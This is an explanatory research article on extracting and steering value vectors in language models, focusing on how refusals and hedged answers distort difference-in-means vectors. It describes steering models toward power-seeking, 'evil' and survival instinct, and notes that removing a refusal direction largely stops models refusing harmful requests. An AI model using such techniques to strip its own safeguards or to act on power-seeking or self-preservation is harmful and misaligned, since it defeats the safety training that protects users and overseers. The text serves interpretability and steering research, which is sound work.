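# How refusals and weak steerability limit the extraction of value vectors from language models

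## Value vectors, steering and refusal: the basic ideas

A value vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between reading a text and producing the next word) that separates text expressing a value from text that does not. The value might be concern for other people's welfare or a wish for status. Researchers extract these vectors to measure how strongly a value is present in what a model reads or writes, and to make the model express it more or less. They usually prompt the model for answers that express the value and answers that lack it, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. This only works well if the model does what the prompt asks. When a chat model refuses to express a value, or expresses it only weakly, researchers get poor activations to average, and sometimes none at all.

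### Schwartz's ten values

Much of this research borrows its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derives ten values from people's bodily needs, their need to coordinate with one another and their groups' need to survive.

| Value | What it aims at |
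|---|---|
| Self-Direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success through competence, by society's standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would harm others or break norms |
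| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one is in regular contact |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

The rows follow Schwartz's circular arrangement of the values, so Universalism at the bottom is next to Self-Direction at the top. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and values further apart conflict more. Power and Achievement are opposite Benevolence and Universalism because people who pursue their own success are likely to hinder those who need their help. Samples from 67 nations fit this arrangement. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) later divided the circle into 19 values, but research on language models mostly uses the original ten.

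Power and Benevolence, for example, are opposing values, and chat models express Benevolence easily. *Value Portrait* (2025) compared 44 models and found that most prioritise Benevolence, Security and Self-Direction. A researcher will seldom have to push such a model for benevolent text, but text that expresses Power is likely to require more prompting.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

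A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes by predicting one token at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process tokens through a series of layers (96 in GPT-3). Steering research mostly relies on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The model first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which starts the token's residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream, partly using information from earlier tokens, and adds the result back. At any point, the stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token that could come next.

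In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model common in this research, the residual stream has 3,584 numbers per token. An individual number need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers looking for Benevolence should therefore look for a direction, which is a particular combination of all the numbers, rather than a single number.

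### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that such directions exist. The classic example comes from older word models, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if the model had a direction for gender. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and sycophancy, among other things, which supports the weak version.

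The weak version is hard to refute, but this also limits what it can support. Finding a direction for sentiment in one model is not evidence that another model has a direction for Power. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the test data. Their best example is a small network that other researchers had trained on the board game Othello. A simple classifier that used the network's activations to identify black and white pieces was right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the categories were changed to "my piece" and "your piece". The network had represented the information linearly, but under a different description from the one first tested. The same could happen with values, because a model may not divide up human motives as Schwartz does.

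The best-known mathematical arguments for linearity apply only to the final layer, but value vectors tend to work best in the middle layers, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) seems right that the strong claim of linearity is almost certainly false for transformers, but that enough concepts are close to being directions to justify looking for them.

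### The difference in means

Suppose a researcher has a positive set of answers that express Benevolence and a negative set of answers that do not. The model processes each answer, and the researcher records the residual stream at one chosen layer. The value vector is then

v = mean(positive set) − mean(negative set)

In an invented two-dimensional example, three benevolent answers have the activations (4, 2), (6, 4) and (5, 3), with a mean of (5, 3). Three other answers have the activations (1, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 2), with a mean of (2, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives v = (3, 1). To measure how far a new text lies in this direction, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in v and add the products. A text at (5, 2) scores 17, and a text at (1, 2) scores 5.

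The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common. If both sets contain answers to the same questions in the same language, the topic and language contribute equally to the two means and cancel. Any difference between the sets stays in v, even if it is unrelated to Benevolence.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, applied the formula to all ten of Schwartz's values. They gave a model 26,334 questions from real chatbot conversations and had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, sort the answers into those that express a given value (the positive set) and those that do not (the negative set). They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in each set, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. The negative set contains answers that lack the value rather than answers that express its opposite.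 If they had subtracted power-hungry answers from benevolent ones, the vector would have mixed "more Benevolence" with "less Power".

A linear classifier can also be used to find a value vector. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) trains one to tell the positive set from the negative set, then uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the value vector. This method still requires two good sets of text. The term "value vector" also has unrelated meanings. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), it means a profile of ten scores, one for each Schwartz value, which the study computes from a model's questionnaire answers. In descriptions of the attention mechanism, it means a quantity the model computes for each token, unrelated to human values.

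### Steering

A researcher can also add the vector to the residual stream while the model is writing:

h → h + αv

Here h is the residual stream of a token at the chosen layer, and α sets the strength. With v = (3, 1), a stream at (2, 4) moves to (8, 6) when α is 2 and to (−1, 3) when α is −1. The model's weights stay the same, but the later layers work from the altered stream. If the vector is good, the output expresses more of the value, or less of it when α is negative. Too large an α spoils the text. Han and colleagues used the largest strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by fewer than five points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that strength was 4. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from text-based games, adding their Power vector raised the model's scores for power-seeking and for violations, and adding their Benevolence vector lowered both.

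By 2022 researchers were steering language models by adding vectors to their activations, but they had to find each vector by gradient descent, which takes many small corrections. A shortcut, computing the vector directly from the difference between two prompts, dates from 2023. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added the difference while the model continued another prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. They called this method activation addition. Later that year Zou and others grouped a wider range of methods for reading and altering a network's representations under the name representation engineering. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli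 and colleagues (2023, often cited as Rimsky) replaced the single pair of prompts with hundreds. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, so the texts differed in a single token, and the vector was the average difference in activations at that token.

Activation addition and contrastive activation addition used text that the model under study had not written. Turner and colleagues chose the prompts for the first method. For the second, Panickssery and colleagues took most of their questions from existing test sets and generated the rest with GPT-4. The model only had to process the word "Love", or a question with the answer already filled in, so it had no opportunity to refuse. More recent methods often use answers that the model writes. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), for example, describes prompting a model to show a character trait and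 then its opposite, and comparing the activations. These answers are presumably closer to the behaviour that researchers care about, but using them makes the extraction depend on the model's compliance.

### Two meanings of "steerability"

Prompt steerability is how much instructions change the values a model expresses, and activation steerability is how much adding a vector to the residual stream changes them. A researcher who extracts a vector from the model's own answers needs prompt steerability to fill the positive set, then measures activation steerability to test the vector.

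Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured activation steerability as the slope of a line. They added a vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded how much the model favoured the answer showing the behaviour over the alternative at each strength, and fitted a straight line to the results. A slope of zero means that the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means that it has the opposite of the intended effect.

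Panickssery and colleagues compared the effects of instructions and vectors in Llama 2 13B Chat. The figures below are the average probabilities, over 50 test questions, that the model gave to the answer showing each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither | Instruction only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
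| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The instruction had a larger effect than the vector on immediate reward and a smaller one on survival instinct, and neither had much effect on sycophancy. The experiment tested one layer and one strength, so it cannot settle which method is stronger in general. But it does show that instructions and vectors can steer the same model to different degrees.

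Much confusion comes from using "steering" for both instructing a model and adding a vector to its activations. If a model "cannot be steered towards Power", this may mean that it disregards instructions to value power, in which case a vector from another source might still shift it towards Power. Or it may mean that someone added a Power vector and it had no effect, in which case the vector, the layer or the strength could be wrong.

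### Refusals, hedges and weak performances

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues any text it is given, including a tyrant's speech. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They fine-tune it on example answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, and often add further reinforcement learning. During post-training, they also train it to refuse some requests. The last row of the table illustrates how strong the tendency to refuse can be. On questions that offered a refusing answer and a complying one, Llama 2 13B Chat assigned a probability of 0.78 to refusing before any intervention.

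Refusal is only the most obvious way a model can fail to comply. Suppose a researcher instructs a chat model to answer as someone who values Power above everything, and asks what to do about a colleague who wants a share of the credit for a project. The model may decline the role, which is an outright refusal. It may recommend taking the credit but then spend three paragraphs on fairness and the colleague's feelings, which is a hedged answer. Or it may play the role weakly, adding a few words about influence and status but giving much the same advice as it would have given without the instruction.

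Outright refusals are usually easy to spot, and a researcher can discard them, though this leaves a smaller positive set. Hedged answers are harder to handle. Schwartz (2022) observes that people pursue competing values through different acts, not in a single one. A hedged answer combines Power and Benevolence in the same text, so no single label fits it. A judge model that has to choose between "expressed" and "not expressed", as in the procedure of Han and colleagues, must classify the whole answer as one or the other. A weakly played role is probably the hardest to detect, because the text contains the right vocabulary and little else.

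This behaviour does not show that the model lacks a representation of Power. If a model declines to speak for domination, its residual stream presumably encodes somewhere that the prompt is about domination. But the standard method relies on answers that express the value, and the model has not given them. This raises the question of what researchers can learn about a value that the model will not express.

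## Where extraction needs the model to comply

Many studies that extract a vector from a model's own answers follow a pipeline that Runjin Chen and others published with Anthropic in 2025. They built it to extract persona vectors, which are the same kind of direction as value vectors but represent character traits such as sycophancy. They tested it on seven traits in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The procedure isn't specific to traits, so a researcher can enter "Power" where Chen and others entered "sycophantic".

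Two later studies reuse the pipeline and report the same settings, with five pairs of instructions, 20 questions and a cut-off score of 50 out of 100. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) applied it to copies of a base model saved at different points in its training. *Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) used it to study AI tutors and graders.

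### Writing the prompts

The researcher starts with the name of a trait and a short description. A helper model turns these into pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), a list of questions, and a scoring prompt for the judge model. Only the helper can refuse at this stage, because the model under study has not written anything yet. Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed short stories about malicious characters for one experiment, but found that frontier models routinely refused to write them.

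*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) includes the template used to prompt a helper model for a positive instruction, which commands the trait, and a negative one, which commands the opposite behaviour. For "impolite", the positive instruction tells the model to be harsh and not to soften its language, and the negative one tells it to stay polite. Unlike the vectors of Han and colleagues, a Power vector from this pipeline would therefore also point away from whatever the helper model described as the opposite of Power.

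When extraction uses opposed instructions, the model is also more likely to refuse one than the other. A chat model will readily follow an instruction to be polite or considerate, so for a value like Power, nearly all the refusals are likely to be of the positive instruction, the one to express the value.

The template requires the helper to write questions that don't openly ask for the trait. One question for "evil", for example, is about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Chat models readily answer this question when they have no special instructions, so a model that refuses it during extraction is probably reacting to the system prompt.

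### Sampling and scoring the answers

Five instructions and 20 questions make 100 prompts on each side, and refusals occur when the model under study answers them. If the researcher samples with some randomness, a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on another try. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, gives the same response every time, so retrying a refused prompt doesn't help. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes an extraction of this kind, with eight instructions on each side instead of five.

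A judge model, often GPT-4.1-mini, then reads each question and answer. It returns a score from 0 to 100 for how strongly the answer shows the trait, or "REFUSAL" if the model clearly declined. Using a separate prompt, it also scores coherence on the same scale to catch garbled text. Most refusals are fluent and on topic, so they would probably get high coherence scores, and only the trait score excludes them.

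Hedged answers are harder to score. One judge might give such an answer 35 for Power and another 60, so with a cut-off of 50, the choice of judge decides whether the answer counts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked two people to check their judge's scores, and each agreed with the judge about 91 per cent of the time. But the check used pairs in which the judge had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70, so it is weak evidence about answers near 50, where hedged answers are likely to fall.

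### Filtering rules

Researchers filter the answers because models do not always express a value when instructed to. If only 30 per cent of the answers to a Power instruction expressed Power and the rest were no different from the negative set, the unfiltered difference in means would point in the right direction but have only 30 per cent of its full length. Refusals are more harmful than ordinary answers because their distinctive features enter the average. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider filtering necessary for a meaningful direction, especially in noisy, barely trained models.

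Studies filter in different ways. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) extracted vectors from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for a tool that helps people design chatbots. They doubled the number of questions to 40, which gave 400 answers per trait across both sides, and used a separate cut-off for each side. Lu and colleagues filtered whole traits and roles.

| Study | What the rule keeps or drops | Condition for keeping it |
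|---|---|---|
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues; Wu and Henriksson | Single answers | A score of about 50 or more for both the intended trait and coherence |
| Karny and colleagues | Single answers | A trait score above 50 in the positive set, or below 50 in the negative set |
| Lu and colleagues, for traits | Whole traits | At least ten prompt pairs whose scores differ by at least 50 |
| Lu and colleagues, for roles | Whole roles | At least ten answers that play the role to the same degree |

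The difference rule is stricter than the cut-offs of Karny and colleagues. On a scale from 0 to 100, two scores can differ by 50 only if the higher is at least 50 and the lower is at most 50. Scores of 55 and 45 would meet the cut-offs, even though the two answers hardly differ.

But the difference rule requires only ten such pairs. Lu and colleagues generated 2,400 answers on each side for each trait, so ten pairs are about 0.4 per cent of the total. (They wrote only five pairs of system prompts per trait, so the ten "prompt pairs" are presumably pairs of answers.) They started with 240 traits and ended with 239 or 240 vectors in each of three models, which suggests that almost every trait passed. It is also unclear from their description whether the weaker answers for a passing trait went into its averages. If they did, a trait could pass with ten good pairs and still get a vector made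 mostly from answers that do not show it.

Lu and colleagues' treatment of roles, such as "bard" or "consultant", seems better suited to partial compliance. The judge sorted 1,200 answers per role by whether the model played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. They then computed separate vectors for full and partial performances, if there were at least ten of each. The 275 roles could have produced 550 vectors per model, but each of the three models produced between 377 and 463. A researcher could do the same with values, extracting "fully Power" and "somewhat Power" separately so that weak performances do not dilute strong ones.

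### From answers to a vector

The researcher computes the difference in means from the surviving answers, averaging over all the response tokens as Han and colleagues did. Because every token in an answer has the same weight, a 40-token disclaimer at the start of a 200-token answer contributes a fifth of that answer's average, even if the model then complies and the judge rightly accepts the answer.

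Measuring the activations before the model starts to write avoids this. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona* takes them from the last token of the prompt, so no word of the answer can enter the average. But the choice of prompts still depended on compliance, because the study generated the answers and kept only the prompts whose answers scored at least 50 for trait and coherence, which left about 200 per condition.

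The pipeline gives one vector per layer, and the researcher has to choose among them. Wu and Henriksson used a layer about halfway through each model. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered with the vectors from several layers and compared the results. The best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Their full search took about 13 GPU hours per trait.

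Choosing a layer by steering requires the model to comply again, because it has to write new answers for the judge to score. If it refuses during steering, a good layer may look like a bad one. Using a fixed middle layer avoids this problem and makes the search unnecessary, but that layer may not be the best one for the model.

### Thirty answers out of a thousand

The pass rate is the share of responses to a value-eliciting prompt that the judge accepts as coherent and expressing the value. Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to each of the 100 positive prompts:

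5 instructions × 20 questions × 10 samples = 1,000 answers

At a pass rate of 3 per cent, 30 answers remain. Moskvoretskii and colleagues generated 100 answers per persona for extraction, so the same pass rate would have left them with three per persona.

The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Going from 1,000 answers to 30 makes the error in the positive mean about 5.8 times as large (√(1,000/30)). Subtracting the negative mean does not remove this error, so all of it passes into the vector.

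A rough calculation shows how far the vector might turn. Suppose that each of the 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's residual stream varies independently from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1, that the true value vector has a length of 10, and that all 1,000 negative answers pass. With n positive answers, the cosine between the extracted vector and the true one is about

10 / √(100 + 3,584 × (1/n + 1/1,000))

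A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are perpendicular.

| Pass rate | Positive answers | Error in the positive mean, relative to 1,000 answers | Cosine with the true vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 300 | 1.8 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 100 | 3.2 | 0.85 |
| 3% | 30 | 5.8 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 10 | 10.0 | 0.47 |

The length and standard deviation are invented, and real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the cosines only illustrate the pattern. The vector changes little as the pass rate falls from 100 to 30 per cent, but deteriorates quickly below that. On these assumptions, Lu and colleagues' minimum of ten answers per role would be too low for a reliable vector.

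The calculation also assumes that the 30 answers are independent, which is unlikely if they come from only a few questions. Suppose two questions supply 15 answers each, and half of the variation between answers comes from the question. Survey statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the share of variation that comes from the question. Here the divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.5 = 8, so the 30 answers give about as much information as four independent ones.

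When the responses that express a value cluster on a few questions, the topics of those questions also don't cancel out. For example, a model might express Power only when one question asks for a king's speech in a play and another asks how to beat a rival at chess, while the negative set still covers all 20 questions. The difference in means would then contain theatre and chess as well as Power, and steering with it might produce more text about those topics. The researcher can remove most of the topic from the vector by restricting the negative set to the same two questions, but the vector would still represent Power only as it appears in those two situations.

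The same thing can happen with instructions if the model refuses four of the five wordings. So a study should report how many answers survive and how many different questions and instructions they come from.

### Which answers survive the filter

With a small model, it is feasible to keep sampling. At a pass rate of 3 per cent, about 33,000 attempts would yield 1,000 positive answers. The larger sample would reduce the random error, but it would not be representative, because a model does not refuse at random.

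Given a Power instruction, a cautious chat model may well recommend asking for a promotion or write a speech for a fictional tyrant, but it is less likely to explain sincerely why the user should dominate a vulnerable relative. Refusals would thus remove the most severe expressions of the value, while the judge's cut-off removes answers that express it subtly. The remaining answers may mostly show overt but harmless ambition, along with some fiction. The vector would then represent only that part of Power, however many answers the researcher collected.

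This selection by filtering is inferred from how the pipeline works, not measured. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who elicited "evil" from the base model OLMo-3-7B by describing a malicious character and a situation, or by giving the model a dialogue or a story to continue. The pass rates were 72 per cent for descriptions, 28 per cent for stories and 14 per cent for dialogues. All three vectors made the model's text more evil, but the cosine between any two was below 0.5.

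The vectors also brought out different kinds of evil. Steering with the description vector produced more attacks on people who had challenged the character. The dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of a moral cause, and very little sadism. This shows that different sets of accepted answers can give quite different vectors for nominally the same trait. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter, though, because the three methods also produce different kinds of text.

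Moskvoretskii and colleagues also repeated the filtering with another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The vectors from the two judges had a cosine of 0.994 for descriptions, 0.983 for stories and 0.928 for dialogues. All three are high, so the exact choice of judge mattered little. But agreement was lower where the pass rate was lower. This would be expected if the choice of texts matters more when fewer pass, although three cases are too few to establish it. The lowest pass rate was still 14 per cent, far above the 3 per cent in the worked example, so the comparison does not cover rates that low.

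A direct test would start with a model that complies fully. The researcher could extract one vector from all its Power answers, a second from only the mildest or most fictional 3 per cent, and a third from a random 3 per cent as a control. If the second vector were much further from the first than the third was, the filter would explain the difference, rather than the smaller sample.

### What the pass rate measures

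The pass rate determines whether this pipeline can run, but it does not measure how strongly a model represents a value. Moskvoretskii and colleagues make this distinction, and found that vectors from training checkpoints with low pass rates could steer as strongly as those from later checkpoints. The two can differ because the pass rate depends on what the model writes after an instruction, and post-training can change this a great deal without removing what the model has learned about the value.

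A model can have a low pass rate without refusing. A barely trained model may fail because its text is incoherent, while a chat model may fail because it refuses, hedges or plays the role weakly. Any of these could produce a pass rate of 3 per cent, but the remedies differ. More training might help the barely trained model, whereas the chat model can already write well enough. Studies should therefore report the refusal rate separately, which is easy when the judge already labels refusals.

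Zeng and colleagues call a trait "intractable" if, among other things, the model will not produce positive examples of it. Whether a trait meets this definition depends partly on the method. They classed "evil" as intractable in gpt-oss-20b because the model's refusals left the positive set empty. But Wu and Henriksson used the same general recipe on the same model and obtained an "evil" vector that strongly affected its answers. The two studies may have differed in their wording, sampling or scoring. An empty positive set is a result for one model under one set of prompts, and a researcher should try other prompts before concluding that the value cannot be extracted.

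## How refusals bend an extracted vector

If some answers in the positive set are refusals, the extraction still produces a vector, whereas an empty set would at least stop it. This vector can have an ordinary length but point largely towards refusal. Filtering removes most outright refusals but can miss some, and it lets through hedged answers that contain refusal-like sentences.

### The mixing formula

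Suppose that the mean activation is m₊ over answers that really express Power, m₋ over the negative set, and m_R over refusals. The researcher wants v = m₊ − m₋. Let r = m_R − m₋ be the shift from the negative mean to the refusal mean. If a share p of the positive set are refusals and the negative set has none, the mean of the positive set is (1 − p)m₊ + p·m_R. Subtracting m₋ gives

estimate = (1 − p)v + p·r

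The refusals shorten the vector's component along v and add a component along r. Answers that lack the value but aren't refusals only shorten the component along v.

How far refusals turn the vector depends on r. For illustration, the table uses an r that is perpendicular to v and three times as long. The last two columns give the average score of each kind of answer on the extracted vector, measured from the negative mean.

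| Refusals in the positive set | Angle between estimate and v | Length of estimate (v = 1) | Score of a real Power answer | Score of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 18° | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 45° | 1.06 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 72° | 1.58 | 0.50 | 4.50 |

When 10 per cent of the responses used to extract the "Power" vector are refusals, a refusal scores as high on the vector as a real expression of Power. At 25 per cent, it scores three times as high. The vector's length hardly changes between 0 and 25 per cent, so measuring it would not reveal the problem.

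The result depends heavily on the assumed length of r. If r were only as long as v, 25 per cent refusals would turn the vector by 18° instead of 45°. But r is probably long, because a real Power answer has much in common with an ordinary answer to the same question, whereas a refusal may hardly mention the question. Refusals also resemble one another, so averaging does not cancel them out. And when researchers average the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers, a ten-token refusal has as much weight as a 200-token answer.

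Now suppose that a share q of the negative set are also refusals, with the same mean m_R. The formula becomes

estimate = (1 − p)v + (p − q)r

If the two refusal rates are equal, the second term disappears. With 25 per cent refusals on both sides, the vector has three quarters of its proper length but the right direction, and a larger steering strength makes up for the loss. The vector's direction therefore changes only when the refusal rates differ. For Power, the refusals are likely to be mainly on the positive side, but for Benevolence a chat model may refuse more on the negative side, where the instruction is to be selfish or cruel. The Benevolence vector would then point partly away from refusal, and a researcher who added it and saw fewer refusals might wrongly credit the change to benevolence.

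This cancellation works only if the refusals on the two sides are alike. Suppose the model refuses the positive instruction because it sounds harmful and the negative one because the question seems to lack context. If the two refusal shifts each have a length of 3, are perpendicular to v and have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, a refusal rate of 25 per cent on both sides turns the vector by 45°, the same angle as a rate of 25 per cent on the positive side alone.

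The formula also applies to accepted answers that contain some refusal-like text. If disclaimers make up a fifth of every positive answer and have activations like those of refusals, p is 0.2. Under the table's assumptions, the vector then turns by 37°.

### Experiments with corrupted data

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experimental test in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, though they used other kinds of bad data instead of refusals. For each of six behaviours, including power-seeking and survival instinct, they took 1,000 pairs of texts and used 800 of them to extract a vector. They then corrupted up to 40 per cent of the pairs and extracted the vector again. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and two 7-billion-parameter models, from the Mistral and OLMo families.

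Replacing pairs with random strings of characters shortened the vector but barely changed its direction. Swapping the positive and negative texts also had little effect on direction, but shortened the vector more. This fits the algebra, because swapping a share p of the pairs leaves (1 − 2p)v, where v is the original vector, so swapping 40 per cent of them leaves a fifth of v. Replacing pairs with pairs for a different behaviour changed the vector's direction and usually made it steer towards that behaviour as well. In a few cases, in the Mistral and OLMo models, the main behaviour weakened without the other becoming stronger.

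Refusals in a positive set share a direction of their own, so they should act like injected pairs for another behaviour. Anderson and colleagues found that steering mostly withstood corruption of 10 to 20 per cent, but this may not carry over to refusals. The vectors for two behaviours are probably similar in length, and if they are perpendicular, 20 per cent corruption turns the extracted vector by only 14°. With the same proportion of refusals, a perpendicular refusal shift three times as long as v would turn it by 37°. Anderson and colleagues also warn that an injected behaviour may go unnoticed because the main behaviour still responds to steering. A researcher who checks only that a Power vector raises Power scores could miss refusal in the same way.

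### How a value comes to look unsteerable

If a researcher tests the vector from the 25 per cent row by adding it to the residual stream, each unit of strength moves the stream 0.75 along v and 0.75 towards refusal.

There is good evidence that steering a model towards refusal can make it refuse more benign requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted eleven refusal directions, each from a different set of prompts that a model should decline or tends to decline. The sets ranged from requests for help with crimes to questions too incomplete to answer. They tested each direction on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. In Gemma-2-9B-it, adding any of the directions raised the refusal rate on benign prompts from 50 per cent to at least 93 per cent. The results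 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat were broadly similar, although the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rates at about 50 per cent.

A contaminated Power vector could therefore make a model refuse harmless questions. The judge would find no Power in the refusals, so its scores would stay flat or fall as the strength increased. The researcher would probably try a larger strength, which would also add more refusal. Activation steerability, measured as the slope that Tan and colleagues use, would be zero or negative, and the researcher would record Power as a value the model cannot be steered towards. Yet the vector did contain a Power component, and the model might have responded to that component if it had been added without the refusal.

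This chain of events is an inference from the formula and from Joad and colleagues' results. They added refusal directions alone, at strengths chosen to produce refusals, but a smaller refusal component inside a value vector might have no visible effect. If the inference is right, the error would be most common for the values that a model most often refuses to express. Researchers already expect those values to be hard to steer, so they would have little reason to doubt the result.

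### One refusal direction or several

The formula treats refusal as a single shift, r. In 2024 Andy Arditi and others reported that a single direction largely controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Most later studies start from this direction. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) lists work that has since complicated this account by finding several refusal directions or by separating the detection of harm from refusal.

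Joad and colleagues' eleven directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Refusals based on safety or content policy clustered together, separately from refusals of requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet the directions had similar effects on how often the model refused, and differed mainly in how they affected the wording of its refusals. One produced statements that the model is not human, another terse expressions of confusion, and another warnings about harm.

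To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and a long tail of features specific to one style or subject. Each direction seems to mix the same core features differently and add some of its own.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found more similar directions for different kinds of refusal than Joad and colleagues did. They compared refusals because the model lacks the knowledge with refusals because the request is unsafe. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts, with one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable version of each, all on the same topic and in the same format. The directions for the two kinds had cosines between 0.70 and 0.79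 across six models. The matched prompts may explain part of the difference from Joad and colleagues, whose prompt sets also differed in topic. Son and colleagues also reported the cosine at the layer where it was highest, which would raise the figure.

A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge refusals, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues interpret refusal as a shared commitment to refuse, followed in later layers by features that specify the reason.

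In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied how many directions are needed to both produce and suppress refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, as Arditi and others had found. Even five directions were not enough when the system prompt told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission. The directions for safety refusals had little effect on these instructed refusals.

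The contrast may be partly due to the method, because Wang and colleagues varied the extraction method as well as the kind of refusal. They extracted the safety directions from harmful and harmless prompts, but the general ones from refusing and compliant answers to harmless questions. Even so, a refusal direction built from harmful requests may not capture every refusal.

Value extraction is likely to produce a mixture of refusals. A chat model told to answer as someone who values Power above everything may object that the advice would hurt someone, that an AI has no ambitions, or that it needs to know more about the situation. Only the objection about harm is clearly a safety refusal. The evidence supports keeping the mixing formula with r as the average shift over the refusals the model actually produced, but not with r as a refusal direction taken from another study.

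Refusals also differ between models. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make refusals more constructive, tested two models on harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both refused and offered an alternative in 13 per cent of its responses, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in 96 per cent. Llama's refusals were often a single stock sentence. If Qwen's refusals got into a positive set, the vector would pick up constructive advice as well as refusal.

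### Recognising harm and refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Zhao and others showed in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, which researchers can extract from the same harmful and harmless prompts by using activations at different tokens. The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction comes from the tokens after it that mark the end of the user's turn.

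*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the two directions agree at each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, their cosine similarity peaked at about layer 12 and dropped in the late layers, where the directions were nearly perpendicular at layer 27. The researchers also extracted both directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's responses. At layer 27, each of these matched the prompt direction for the same concept and was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the other concept. They found the same structure in five families of models.

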